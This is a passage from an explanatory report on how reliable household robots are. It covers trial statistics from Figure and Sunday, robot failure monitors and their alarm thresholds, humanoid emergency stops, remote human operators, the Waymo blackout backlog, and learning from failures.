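The trials were not independent, however, because Figure ran many of them in the same homes. If a bedroom has only a narrow gap between bed and wall, the robot will probably struggle there every time. In the extreme case, each home would produce only successes or only failures. The 420 trials would then contain no more information than 30 trials, one per home, and the interval would run from about 39% to 74%.

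Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per home, on average 14, and ρ measures how much more alike two trials in the same home are than two trials in different homes. It is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if all trials in the same home have the same result. The interval widens by a factor of √D. With ρ = 0.1, D is 2.3 and the interval is 49% to 64%. With ρ = 0.3, D is 4.9 and the interval is 46% to 67%.

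ρ cannot be calculated from the totals. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. That rules out the extreme case, in which some homes had only failures, but success rates could still have differed widely between homes.

Those differences affect how much a buyer gains from letting the robot try again. If attempts were independent, two tries would get the chore done about 81% of the time (1 − 0.44²). A second try would help much less in a household with the narrow gap beside the bed, because the robot would face the same obstacle again.

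The interval also applies only to homes like these, which were all in one region and chosen by Figure. 凤凰网 objects that rented homes may lack much of the everyday mess, such as Lego bricks on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa.

### Sixty-one actions in a row

Whole-task success depends heavily on the length of the task. Helix 02's run with the dishwasher took 61 separate actions, as Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reported. If a robot succeeds at each action 99% of the time, and a single failure spoils the run, it completes all 61 with probability

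0.99⁶¹ ≈ 0.54

A robot that almost never fails at any single action would therefore leave the dishwasher unfinished on nearly half of all evenings. To finish 95% of the time, it could fail at only about one action in 1,200. A video of one successful run could come from a robot with either failure rate.

The same arithmetic helps interpret the 30-home trial. The robot completed the toy task least often, at 40%, but that task also had the most parts. If failures are independent, a 40% chance of picking up all 14 toys corresponds to about 94% per toy, and a 62% chance of folding all four towels corresponds to about 89% per towel. The robot may therefore have been better at picking up toys than at folding towels, although the table seems to show the opposite. At the same success rate per toy, it would have completed a five-toy task about 72% of the time.

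In practice, failures are not independent, and a robot can sometimes recover from them. According to Infobae, Helix 2.5 sometimes backed away to reposition itself, or walked round the whole bed to correct a bad fold. If a robot repaired half its failed actions in this way, its success rate per action would rise from 99% to 99.5%, and it would complete all 61 actions about 74% of the time.

### Laundry at 99.1%

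Two months before Figure's trial, Sunday reported a far higher number for its robot Memo, which has wheels instead of legs. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the new model succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) at folding laundry in homes it had not seen. The garments ranged from shorts to blouses and from XXS to 8XL, and started out crumpled in a basket, in a pile on the bed or on the floor. Sunday used the same weights throughout and collected no training data for the task in the test homes.

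Sunday also tested how the amount of pretraining affects a model's performance in new settings. It gave several versions of the model the same further training, then tested each in familiar settings and with new rooms, garments and arrangements. The version with no pretraining succeeded 96% of the time in familiar settings but only 14% in new ones. With an eighth of the pretraining data, the model succeeded 100% of the time in familiar settings and 90% in new ones. With all the data, the difference between settings disappeared. Each rate comes from 50 attempts.

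The 14% is close to the 8% that Figure measured without pretraining. One can therefore infer almost nothing about performance elsewhere from a high laboratory score without knowing what the robot learned before. Both companies benefit from showing that their data works, but they found this pattern with different robots and different data, and π0.5 had shown it a year earlier.

The quality of the data also mattered. In another of Sunday's experiments, a model trained on an eighth of the data succeeded 75.6% of the time when the company selected that eighth for quality, and 43.8% of the time when it sampled the data evenly. The 75.6% rate is well below the 90% in the other experiment with about the same amount of data, so the two tests evidently differed in difficulty or method.

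The finished model's success rate varied little across the conditions Sunday tested. It succeeded in 99.2% of attempts with light bed sheets and 98.0% with dark ones, and in 98.5% to 100% of attempts from either side or the foot of the bed. It failed only three times in 149 attempts with dark sheets, so the difference between light and dark may be due to chance.

### Why 99.1% and 56% cannot be compared

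Sunday counted each garment separately, while Figure counted a towel trial as a success only if the robot had dealt with all four towels. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds with 99.1% of garments gets through a basket of 20 without a failure about 83% of the time (0.991²⁰).

The two companies also treated time differently. Memo took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment, including retries, and one in ten of its successful folds took longer than 3 minutes 14 seconds. Those folds would have counted as failures under Figure's three-minute limit, and Sunday's success rate would have been at most 89%, the same as the rate per towel estimated above for Helix 2.5. The time limit alone could therefore account for the difference between the two success rates. This does not show that the robots are equally good, because shirts are harder to fold than towels and Memo might have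 worked faster under a time limit.

Figure and Sunday also judged quality differently. Infobae reports that the four corners of Figure's towels had to come within an inch of each other. Sunday counted a garment as a success if the robot folded and stacked it. It graded neatness separately, taking off one of five stars if edges were more than two inches apart, and the average was 4.72 stars.

The robots' bodies also matter, because Memo can adjust its height and lean over the bed without having to balance on two legs. Figure's robot had to walk among the furniture to find 13 to 15 toys, and walk round the bed to reach the far corner of the duvet. Sunday left out socks, underwear and accessories because, Sunday said, people usually pair or sort these instead of folding them.

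Sunday argues that a claim of reliability means little without a statement of its scope and of the work needed to adapt the robot to each new home. It adds that a robot that does a few valuable chores reliably may be more useful than one that does every chore 60% of the time. This is a fair point about products, because a family can plan around a robot that only folds shirts but has to check on one that makes the bed two times out of three. But it does not show whether a general-purpose robot is close, because Sunday's evidence for reliability covers only one chore. Sunday also shows Memo vacuuming and making coffee, but says it has not yet tested those skills to the same standard.

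### Headlines, benchmarks and outside checks

People sometimes present success rates from simulation as results for real robots. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's move into physical spaces as still early. Ticong (2026) drew on the report in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* to say that humanoid robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That figure reportedly comes from a 12.4% success rate on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household activities.

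BEHAVIOR-1K's 12.4% was measured in simulation, without a physical robot. A simulated score can be too low if the simulator handles cloth or contact badly, or too high if it leaves out things that would go wrong in a real kitchen. In the trolley-pushing experiment with Gemini, two models came out in the wrong order when tested in a simulated copy of the room. BEHAVIOR-1K is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but Figure's 56% is not an improvement on that score, because the chores, robots and environments were different.

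In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the evidence for specific tasks in industry, households and navigation. For each task, they asked how reliable, fast and costly the robots were and how well they adapted to new conditions. They warn that a robot can seem to have solved a task in a demonstration and still be brittle in use. Sunday's post covers reliability, speed and adaptation but not cost, whereas a single success rate covers only reliability.

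The results of both home trials also come from the companies themselves. In Sunday's trial, trained annotators graded every attempt and a second annotator reviewed each grade, but Sunday employed them all. Its post does not give the number of homes, so readers cannot adjust the margin of error for attempts being grouped by home, as they can for Figure's trial. Figure's numbers have had no independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

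Sunday says that anyone can watch video of every attempt it evaluated, so an outsider could at least check the grades. Adcock posted four hours of footage from the 30 homes. That is about 34 seconds for each of the 420 trials, so the footage shows only a selection unless Figure sped it up a great deal. Watching either company's videos does not let an outsider choose the home or the towels used in a test.

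Independent testing is expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, from the newsletter It Can Think, explains that testers need robots or large simulations, and that with real robots somebody has to put everything back after each attempt. Testers can save effort by running a tournament, where they compare two policies at a time and calculate ratings like those of chess players. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*, from the same newsletter, recommends this format and gives RoboArena, a community-run service, as an example. Because many people contribute tasks, developers also find it harder to tune a policy to the test.

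RoboArena relies on volunteers to compare the policies, and some teams that signed up as assessors often did not complete the comparisons assigned to them. If assessors can drop a comparison after seeing how it is going, the ratings may become biased. The ratings also show only how the policies rank against each other, but a household would want to know how often the best one fails.

### Holson's challenges

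When Benjie Holson set the challenges for his Robot Olympics in September 2025, he expected that robots would need a sense of force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, he told Scientific American. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, and Holson concluded that more video demonstrations had been enough.

The demonstrations refuted a prediction about hardware. They did not test whether the robots could cope with the unfamiliar, because somebody had first steered the robot through each chore, hundreds of times by Holson's account. They also did not test a humanoid's balance, because the robots were arms with grippers.

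Holson's chores tested how difficult a movement a robot can learn from examples, while the home trials by Figure and Sunday tested how far simpler movements carry over to other homes. To wash a greasy pan in a stranger's kitchen, a robot would have to make a difficult movement in an unfamiliar home. Even with practice, robots succeeded at Holson's chores 52% of the time on average, and they would probably do worse in a new kitchen.

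### The four levels of novelty

Sorted by what was new to the robot, the results cluster on two of the four levels.

| Test | New objects | New places | New tasks | Unforeseen situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes, including new kinds | Three real homes and mock rooms | No | Videos of people interfering, no counts |
| Helix 2.5 | Toys, towels, bedding | 30 homes | No | Not tested |
| ACT-2 | Garments | Homes, number not given | Four folding techniques, one demonstration each | Videos of disturbances, no counts |
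| Holson's challenges | Not the purpose | Not the purpose | Trained on every chore | Not tested |

BEHAVIOR-1K does not fit in the table because it has no physical homes and an overall success rate does not show what was new in each activity. The survey by Rivière and Denain collects other people's tests, which can belong to any level.

Hundreds of trials have now tested robots with new objects and in new places, at least for toys, bedding and laundry. Hardly any of these objects could break. Squeezing a towel too hard doesn't damage it, so the trials provide little evidence of how a robot would handle the cracked glass, even though both would count as new objects.

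There is much less evidence on new tasks. Sunday trained four copies of its model, each on a single demonstration of a different way of folding, and all four could then use the new technique on a garment they had not trained on. Learning from one demonstration is impressive, but the model could already fold, so a new technique is a small step. π0.7's use of an air fryer was a larger step, but it required coaching. None of the home trials included a chore for which the robot had no examples.

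The tests include almost no unforeseen situations. Physical Intelligence filmed people disturbing π0.5 while it worked and found that it could adjust. Videos from the company Sunday include one with a child and one in which somebody deliberately gets in the robot's way. These results are encouraging, but the companies anticipated the disturbances, and a few clips are not enough to establish a failure rate. A child is also in much less danger when disturbing the laundry than when reaching for a knife.

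More trials of the same kind would do little to fill this gap. If a dangerous event happens once in 10,000 chores, the 1,205 trials that Figure and Sunday ran with their finished models would have had only about an 11% chance of including one. Even if all 785 of Sunday's attempts had succeeded, the data would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 1 in 260, or more than one failure a year for a chore done daily.

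For rare events, the kind of failure matters more than the rate. Figure's robot failed 183 of its 420 trials, but under the test's rules, a towel left beside the basket counted the same as a robot that somebody had to stop. A family would hardly mind the misplaced towel, but a robot that sometimes has to be stopped is safe only while a person is watching and ready to step in, as Figure's staff were in the rented homes.

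## Unforeseen situations: detection, human help and learning on the job

Nobody will stand beside a household robot all day, ready to step in as Figure's staff were in the rented homes. The robot has to detect for itself when something has gone wrong, respond without making matters worse, and get help if it needs it. This is hardest in an unforeseen situation, because no training example shows the right response. If shards from the cracked glass are in the salad, a policy trained only on intact glasses may move on to the next plate.

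### A monitor beside the policy

The usual remedy is a second, much smaller program that runs alongside the policy. It works in a loop:

1. The policy takes in the camera images and the instruction, and plans its next movements.
2. The monitor calculates a score from the images, the policy's internal features or the planned movements. A higher score means that the run looks more like a failure.
3. The monitor compares the score with a threshold, which the developers have set using earlier successful runs.
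4. If the score is above the threshold, the robot stops, tries something else or calls a person.

Monitors differ mostly in what they score. *VLA-Scope* (2026) describes several designs, including FIPER and Sentinel. FIPER combines how unfamiliar the images are with how uncertain the policy is about which movement to make. Sentinel checks whether successive plans agree, since they usually overlap in time and a conflict between them probably means the policy has no good plan. It also uses a vision-language model to judge the robot's progress.

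Unfamiliarity alone is a poor sign that a general-purpose robot is failing. Nearly everything in a stranger's kitchen is a little unfamiliar, so a monitor that relied on unfamiliarity would constantly raise false alarms. *SAFE* (2025) makes this objection and instead trains its monitor on both successful and failed runs. A network of only one or two layers computes a failure score from the internal features of a vision-language-action model. People only have to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong.

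This works because failures at different tasks produce somewhat similar features inside the model. When the researchers plotted these features, those from failing runs fell into the same region even when the tasks differed. In one run, the features entered that region when the robot dropped a pot. An alarm at that point would be too late to keep a glass from breaking, but it could still stop the robot from serving the salad.

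### A threshold from nineteen good runs

Suppose developers record 19 successful runs of clearing the table and note the highest score in each. They will accept a false alarm in at most 10% of successful runs, so α = 0.1. A method called conformal prediction tells them to sort the n scores and use the one in position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

The brackets mean rounding up. If the four highest scores are 0.41, 0.44, 0.52 and 0.61 (invented numbers), the 18th score is 0.52, and the robot raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds 0.52.

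If the next successful run is of the same kind as the first 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 0.52 only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2/20, or 10%, chance. This calculation makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

*SAFE* uses a version in which the threshold changes during the run, because some moments are always harder than others:

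δₜ = μₜ + hₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at time t and hₜ is a margin. The threshold might be 0.20 + 0.15 while the arm is reaching and 0.40 + 0.15 while the fingers close. *FailureSpot* (2026) also varies its threshold over time, and tries to identify when in a run the failure began. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) keeps its thresholds constant but uses two scores, and raises an alarm if either is too high. That should catch more failures, but it can also raise more false alarms. If each score triggers a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, the two together could do so in up to 10%.

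The guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also holds only while new runs resemble the earlier ones, which excludes unforeseen situations. Developers have to measure how many failures a monitor catches.

### How many failures the monitors catch

*SAFE* tested its monitor on three vision-language-action models and kept some tasks out of the monitor's training. The table shows average results in simulation. Each number is the percent chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50.

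| What the monitor scores | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spread among ten sampled gripper movements | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Distance between internal features and those of earlier runs | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Failure score learned by *SAFE* | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The second row leaves out the OpenVLA model because it plans one action at a time, so its plans never overlap. *SAFE* had the best average on unseen tasks but came first in only two of the four combinations of model and benchmark, so its lead is not settled.

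A monitor with a score of 78 would catch about 42% of failures if its threshold allowed false alarms in 10% of successful runs, and about 29% if it allowed them in 5%. These are rough conversions, not measured rates, and they assume that the monitor's scores for successful and failed runs follow bell curves with the same spread. They suggest that a monitor of this quality would miss more than half of the failures on tasks it had not seen.

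No threshold helps with a crack that the camera cannot see, because the monitor gets the same images as the policy.

### Retry, replan, stop or ask

After an alarm, the robot still has to decide what to do next. Trying again can make things worse, since reaching into the salad a second time may spread the shards. The robot can also replan by choosing another grip or route, but to choose sensibly it needs some idea of what went wrong.

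Current monitors are bad at identifying the type of failure outside familiar conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested three versions of a monitor on a real robot, where random guessing would pick the right type 20% of the time. They were right 54–57% of the time in the familiar part of the test, but only 13–22% in the unfamiliar part. Allowing three guesses did not reliably beat chance either, as the right type was among them 58–70% of the time, against 60% for random guesses.

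A robot in a new situation may therefore correctly detect that something is wrong but give a useless diagnosis. It needs a response that is reasonable whatever has happened, usually stopping or asking a person.

### New rules in the middle of a game

Diagnosis may matter less than this suggests, judging by SAIL-ON, the largest attempt so far to test AI on surprises. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the programme from 2019 to 2023. According to its *SAIL-ON* page, DARPA started the programme because AI adapts badly to the constantly changing conditions that troops face.

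Ten teams in the programme built agents, and six others designed surprises and kept them secret from the builders. The domains included Minecraft, Angry Birds and Monopoly. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the types of surprise with chess. A player who captures a piece might lose the capturing piece, or all pieces might move forward one square every three turns.

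*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) explains how the Monopoly test works. An agent plays a series of, say, 40 games, and something changes from the tenth game on. Nobody tells the agent when the change comes or what it is. Some changes are obvious, but others, such as a biased die, can be detected only statistically. In one demonstration, every property except the two most expensive turned green. The agents could not adapt, and a game could go on forever unless one player got lucky.

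The main measure compares the new agent with an ordinary one:

reaction performance = (new agent's results after the change) / (ordinary agent's results before it)

If the ordinary agent used to win 50% of its games and the new agent wins 20% of the first few games after the change, the ratio is 0.4. If the new agent wins 40% over all the later games, the ratio is 0.8.

Two of the programme's lessons are directly relevant to robots. First, agents that detected a change more accurately did not necessarily cope with it better, since some agents played in a way that the change hardly affected. Second, agents that could describe what had changed did not adapt significantly better. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports that a relatively simple planning agent beat the other teams' Monopoly agents in an independent evaluation.

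For a household robot, this favours habits that are safe in many situations over diagnosing each situation. A robot that always carries knives with the blade down and keeps them away from the table's edge leaves less within a child's reach, whether or not it has noticed the child.

Holder and colleagues reported that people still did better than the agents at handling physical surprises in an Angry Birds simulator. That comparison is from 2024, and its agents are much older than the model that worked out the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, so it is weak evidence about today's best systems. The format was also forgiving, because a Monopoly agent can lose several games while it works out the new rules, whereas a robot making dinner has only one attempt.

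### Stopping on two legs

Stopping is a good default for a robot on wheels, such as Sunday's Memo, which can lock its wheels and stay where it is. But a legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, and its knees fold if the power goes off.

NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, weighs 30 kilograms, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. If its centre of mass dropped 0.7 metres in a fall, it would release

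m · g · h = 30 × 9.8 × 0.7 ≈ 206 joules

which is about what a 20-kilogram suitcase releases when it falls from a metre up. NEO has a soft body in a knitted suit to make contact safer, which would help, though a toddler underneath would still be in trouble.

Attack of the Fanboy's *How Much Does Tau Robotics' Home Cleaning Robot Cost?* reports that Ken Goldberg told CBS News that humanoids are heavier than they look, and that one trying to get up after a fall may thrash about and hit whoever is nearby. He would not want one near a child or a baby.

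Safety standards were developed around machines that stay put when they lose power. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three kinds of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 stops the machine and then cuts the power, and category 2 stops the machine and leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors off. A humanoid could meet category 1 by sitting or kneeling down first, which takes time and a clear patch of floor. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. In 2025 ISO was working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright, but it was for industrial robots, not home robots.

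The obvious alternative is for the robot to stand still with the power on. This requires a working balance controller and a battery with charge left, so it fails in some of the cases where a robot most needs to stop. It can also be unsafe, depending on what the robot is holding. If the robot freezes with the knife in its gripper at table height, the child can still reach the blade.

### People on call

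If the robot can't solve a problem, a person can take over by remote control. Two companies have built this into their products.

1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO could do only the most basic things by itself, such as opening a door, and any task longer than about 30 seconds was probably too much for it. For other tasks, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee steers the robot using a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania adds that the owner has to approve each connection, that lights on the robot's head change colour while somebody is connected, and that cooking is blocked at first. In an early press trial, with a person steering throughout, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

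Booked sessions deal with new tasks, such as preparing for dinner guests, but not with unforeseen situations, such as a glass breaking, because nobody knows in advance when to book one.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, involves people much more closely in its robots' work. It sends humanoids to clean homes, and in August 2026 it charged $30 an hour (Song, 2026, *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*). By November it charged $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026) summarises a reporter's two bookings. On the first visit the robot struggled with the front steps, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, although the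 robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

Accounts differ on how much of this is AI. A customer whose video drew millions of views said that a person controlled her robot completely. Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, said the robots use AI that technicians supervise and can override. He conceded that the robots can't climb stairs or decide where to vacuum without direction, and that most of this direction comes from people. A co-founder said in November that the robots can vacuum and mop unaided.

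Whoever was controlling the robot, a person with ordinary common sense was watching through its cameras, and the taps were still dripping at the end. Some of the shortfall must come from the robot's hands, its senses and the connection, which would limit a smarter AI too. Likewise, a clean kitchen after such a visit is good evidence that the robot's body can do the work, but almost no evidence that the robot can do it autonomously.

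Autonomy could be measured by how often people step in per hour of work. Neither 1X nor Tau seems to have published this figure, though the business case depends on it. If each robot needs an operator all the time, the service saves little more than the cleaner's journey. If each needs six minutes of help an hour, one operator could in theory look after ten. Koch expects technicians to be phased out around 2028 or 2029, but Koch's company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by November 2026. NEO is at a similarly early stage. 1X's factory in California is producing robots, but customers outside the United States will get theirs in 2027 at the earliest.

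Both companies also use these sessions as training data, so each rescue should make the next one less likely.

### When every robot asks at once

One operator can support ten robots only if the robots need help at different times. Robotaxis, which have dealt with the public for much longer than household humanoids, ran into this problem one Saturday in San Francisco, when they needed help at the same time.

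On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's driverless cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Many did, but Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped with their hazard lights blinking, a few of them in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

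Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that, as a precaution, a car at a dark traffic signal would occasionally ask a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog built up, and cars waited in traffic for answers.

A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they answer 20 a minute, and on a normal day five arrive. If an outage raises that to 40, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes another ten minutes to reach the front. (The numbers are invented.)

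Waymo had foreseen dark traffic lights but had apparently not planned for thousands of them on one afternoon. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the remote helpers deal with each car separately instead of treating the fleet as one system.

Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Three days later it announced plans to update its software, revise its emergency procedures, and extend its training for first responders. The software updates would tell the cars about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. These plans addressed the outage that had just happened. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove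 that it can handle an earthquake, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Household robots would have the same weakness. A power cut in the evening could leave thousands of them in the dark, all asking for help. If it also took down their internet connections, nobody could answer. Unlike a parked car, a humanoid robot could also fall over while it waited.

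### Learning from the failure afterwards

After a failure, developers can train the policy on what went wrong. The clearest measurements come from Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, a forerunner of π0.7. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, combined practice, corrections and reinforcement learning on a pair of real arms. Each round has three stages:

- The robot attempts the task many times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
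- A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts get a large penalty.
- The policy trains on all the attempts, with labels that work much like π0.7's quality labels. Here each label marks a stretch of movement as better or worse than expected.

The label depends on a quantity called the advantage. With a reward of −1 for every step,

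A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

where V is the predicted future reward. Suppose the value function predicts 400 more steps, so V = −400, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. Then A = −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot got 30 steps further than expected. If it had fumbled the cup and the prediction had risen to 600, A would be −50 − 600 + 400 = −250. Corrections by an operator always count as better.

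This practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which were making espresso and folding varied laundry. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

In one experiment, researchers focused on a single mistake the policy often made, folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They started every attempt from the position that tended to cause this. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections from operators, the policy folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

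That is an impressive repair, but it took 1,200 repetitions of a known problem. Such practice is impractical for a glass that breaks over a salad and too dangerous for a situation involving a child and a knife. People also had to judge the attempts, correct some of them and put everything back. The robot did not learn while it worked. Instead, the company collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and loaded it again. Holder and colleagues distinguish retraining by developers, which is also how self-driving cars improve, from adapting on the spot. Only adapting on the spot helps the household where a problem first occurs.

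Retraining can damage a robot's existing skills. All of a network's skills share the same weights, so changes that fix the collar can make the robot worse at pouring coffee. In severe cases, known as catastrophic forgetting, a system abruptly loses what it had learned before. The usual defences are to mix old examples into the new training or to penalise changes to weights that earlier skills depend on. Amin and colleagues began each round from the original pretrained model instead of the previous round's version, which they found useful for avoiding drift. They also trained a separate specialist model for each task, and the gains they report are for tasks the robot had practised. A household robot would have to keep all of its skills through every update, and its owner would want the old skills checked.

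### The arithmetic of rare failures

Checking takes a great many trials when failures are rare. Suppose a robot completes 300 chores without a failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make the record less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 3/n, so 300 perfect trials show only that it is probably below 1%. If none of Tau's first 200 cleanings had hurt anybody, injuries could still happen in up to 1.5% of visits, even with people at the controls.

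To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a robot would need to complete 30,000 chores without a failure. At 20 a day, one robot would take about four years. A fleet of 1,000 would take a day and a half, which is a strong argument for learning from fleets if the homes are varied and all the robots run the same policy. But each retraining produces a new policy, so strictly speaking the count starts again. A company that updates its robots each week to fix the latest failure may never have a long record for the version in people's homes.

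Common failures are easier to count. Sunday measured a 99.1% success rate for single garments. At that rate, a robot doing 20 tasks a day would fail about once every five or six days. If a monitor caught 42% of failures and raised a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, as in the rough conversion above, the family would get about two false alarms a day and a real alarm about once every 13 days. They would probably stop paying attention to the alarms within a week.
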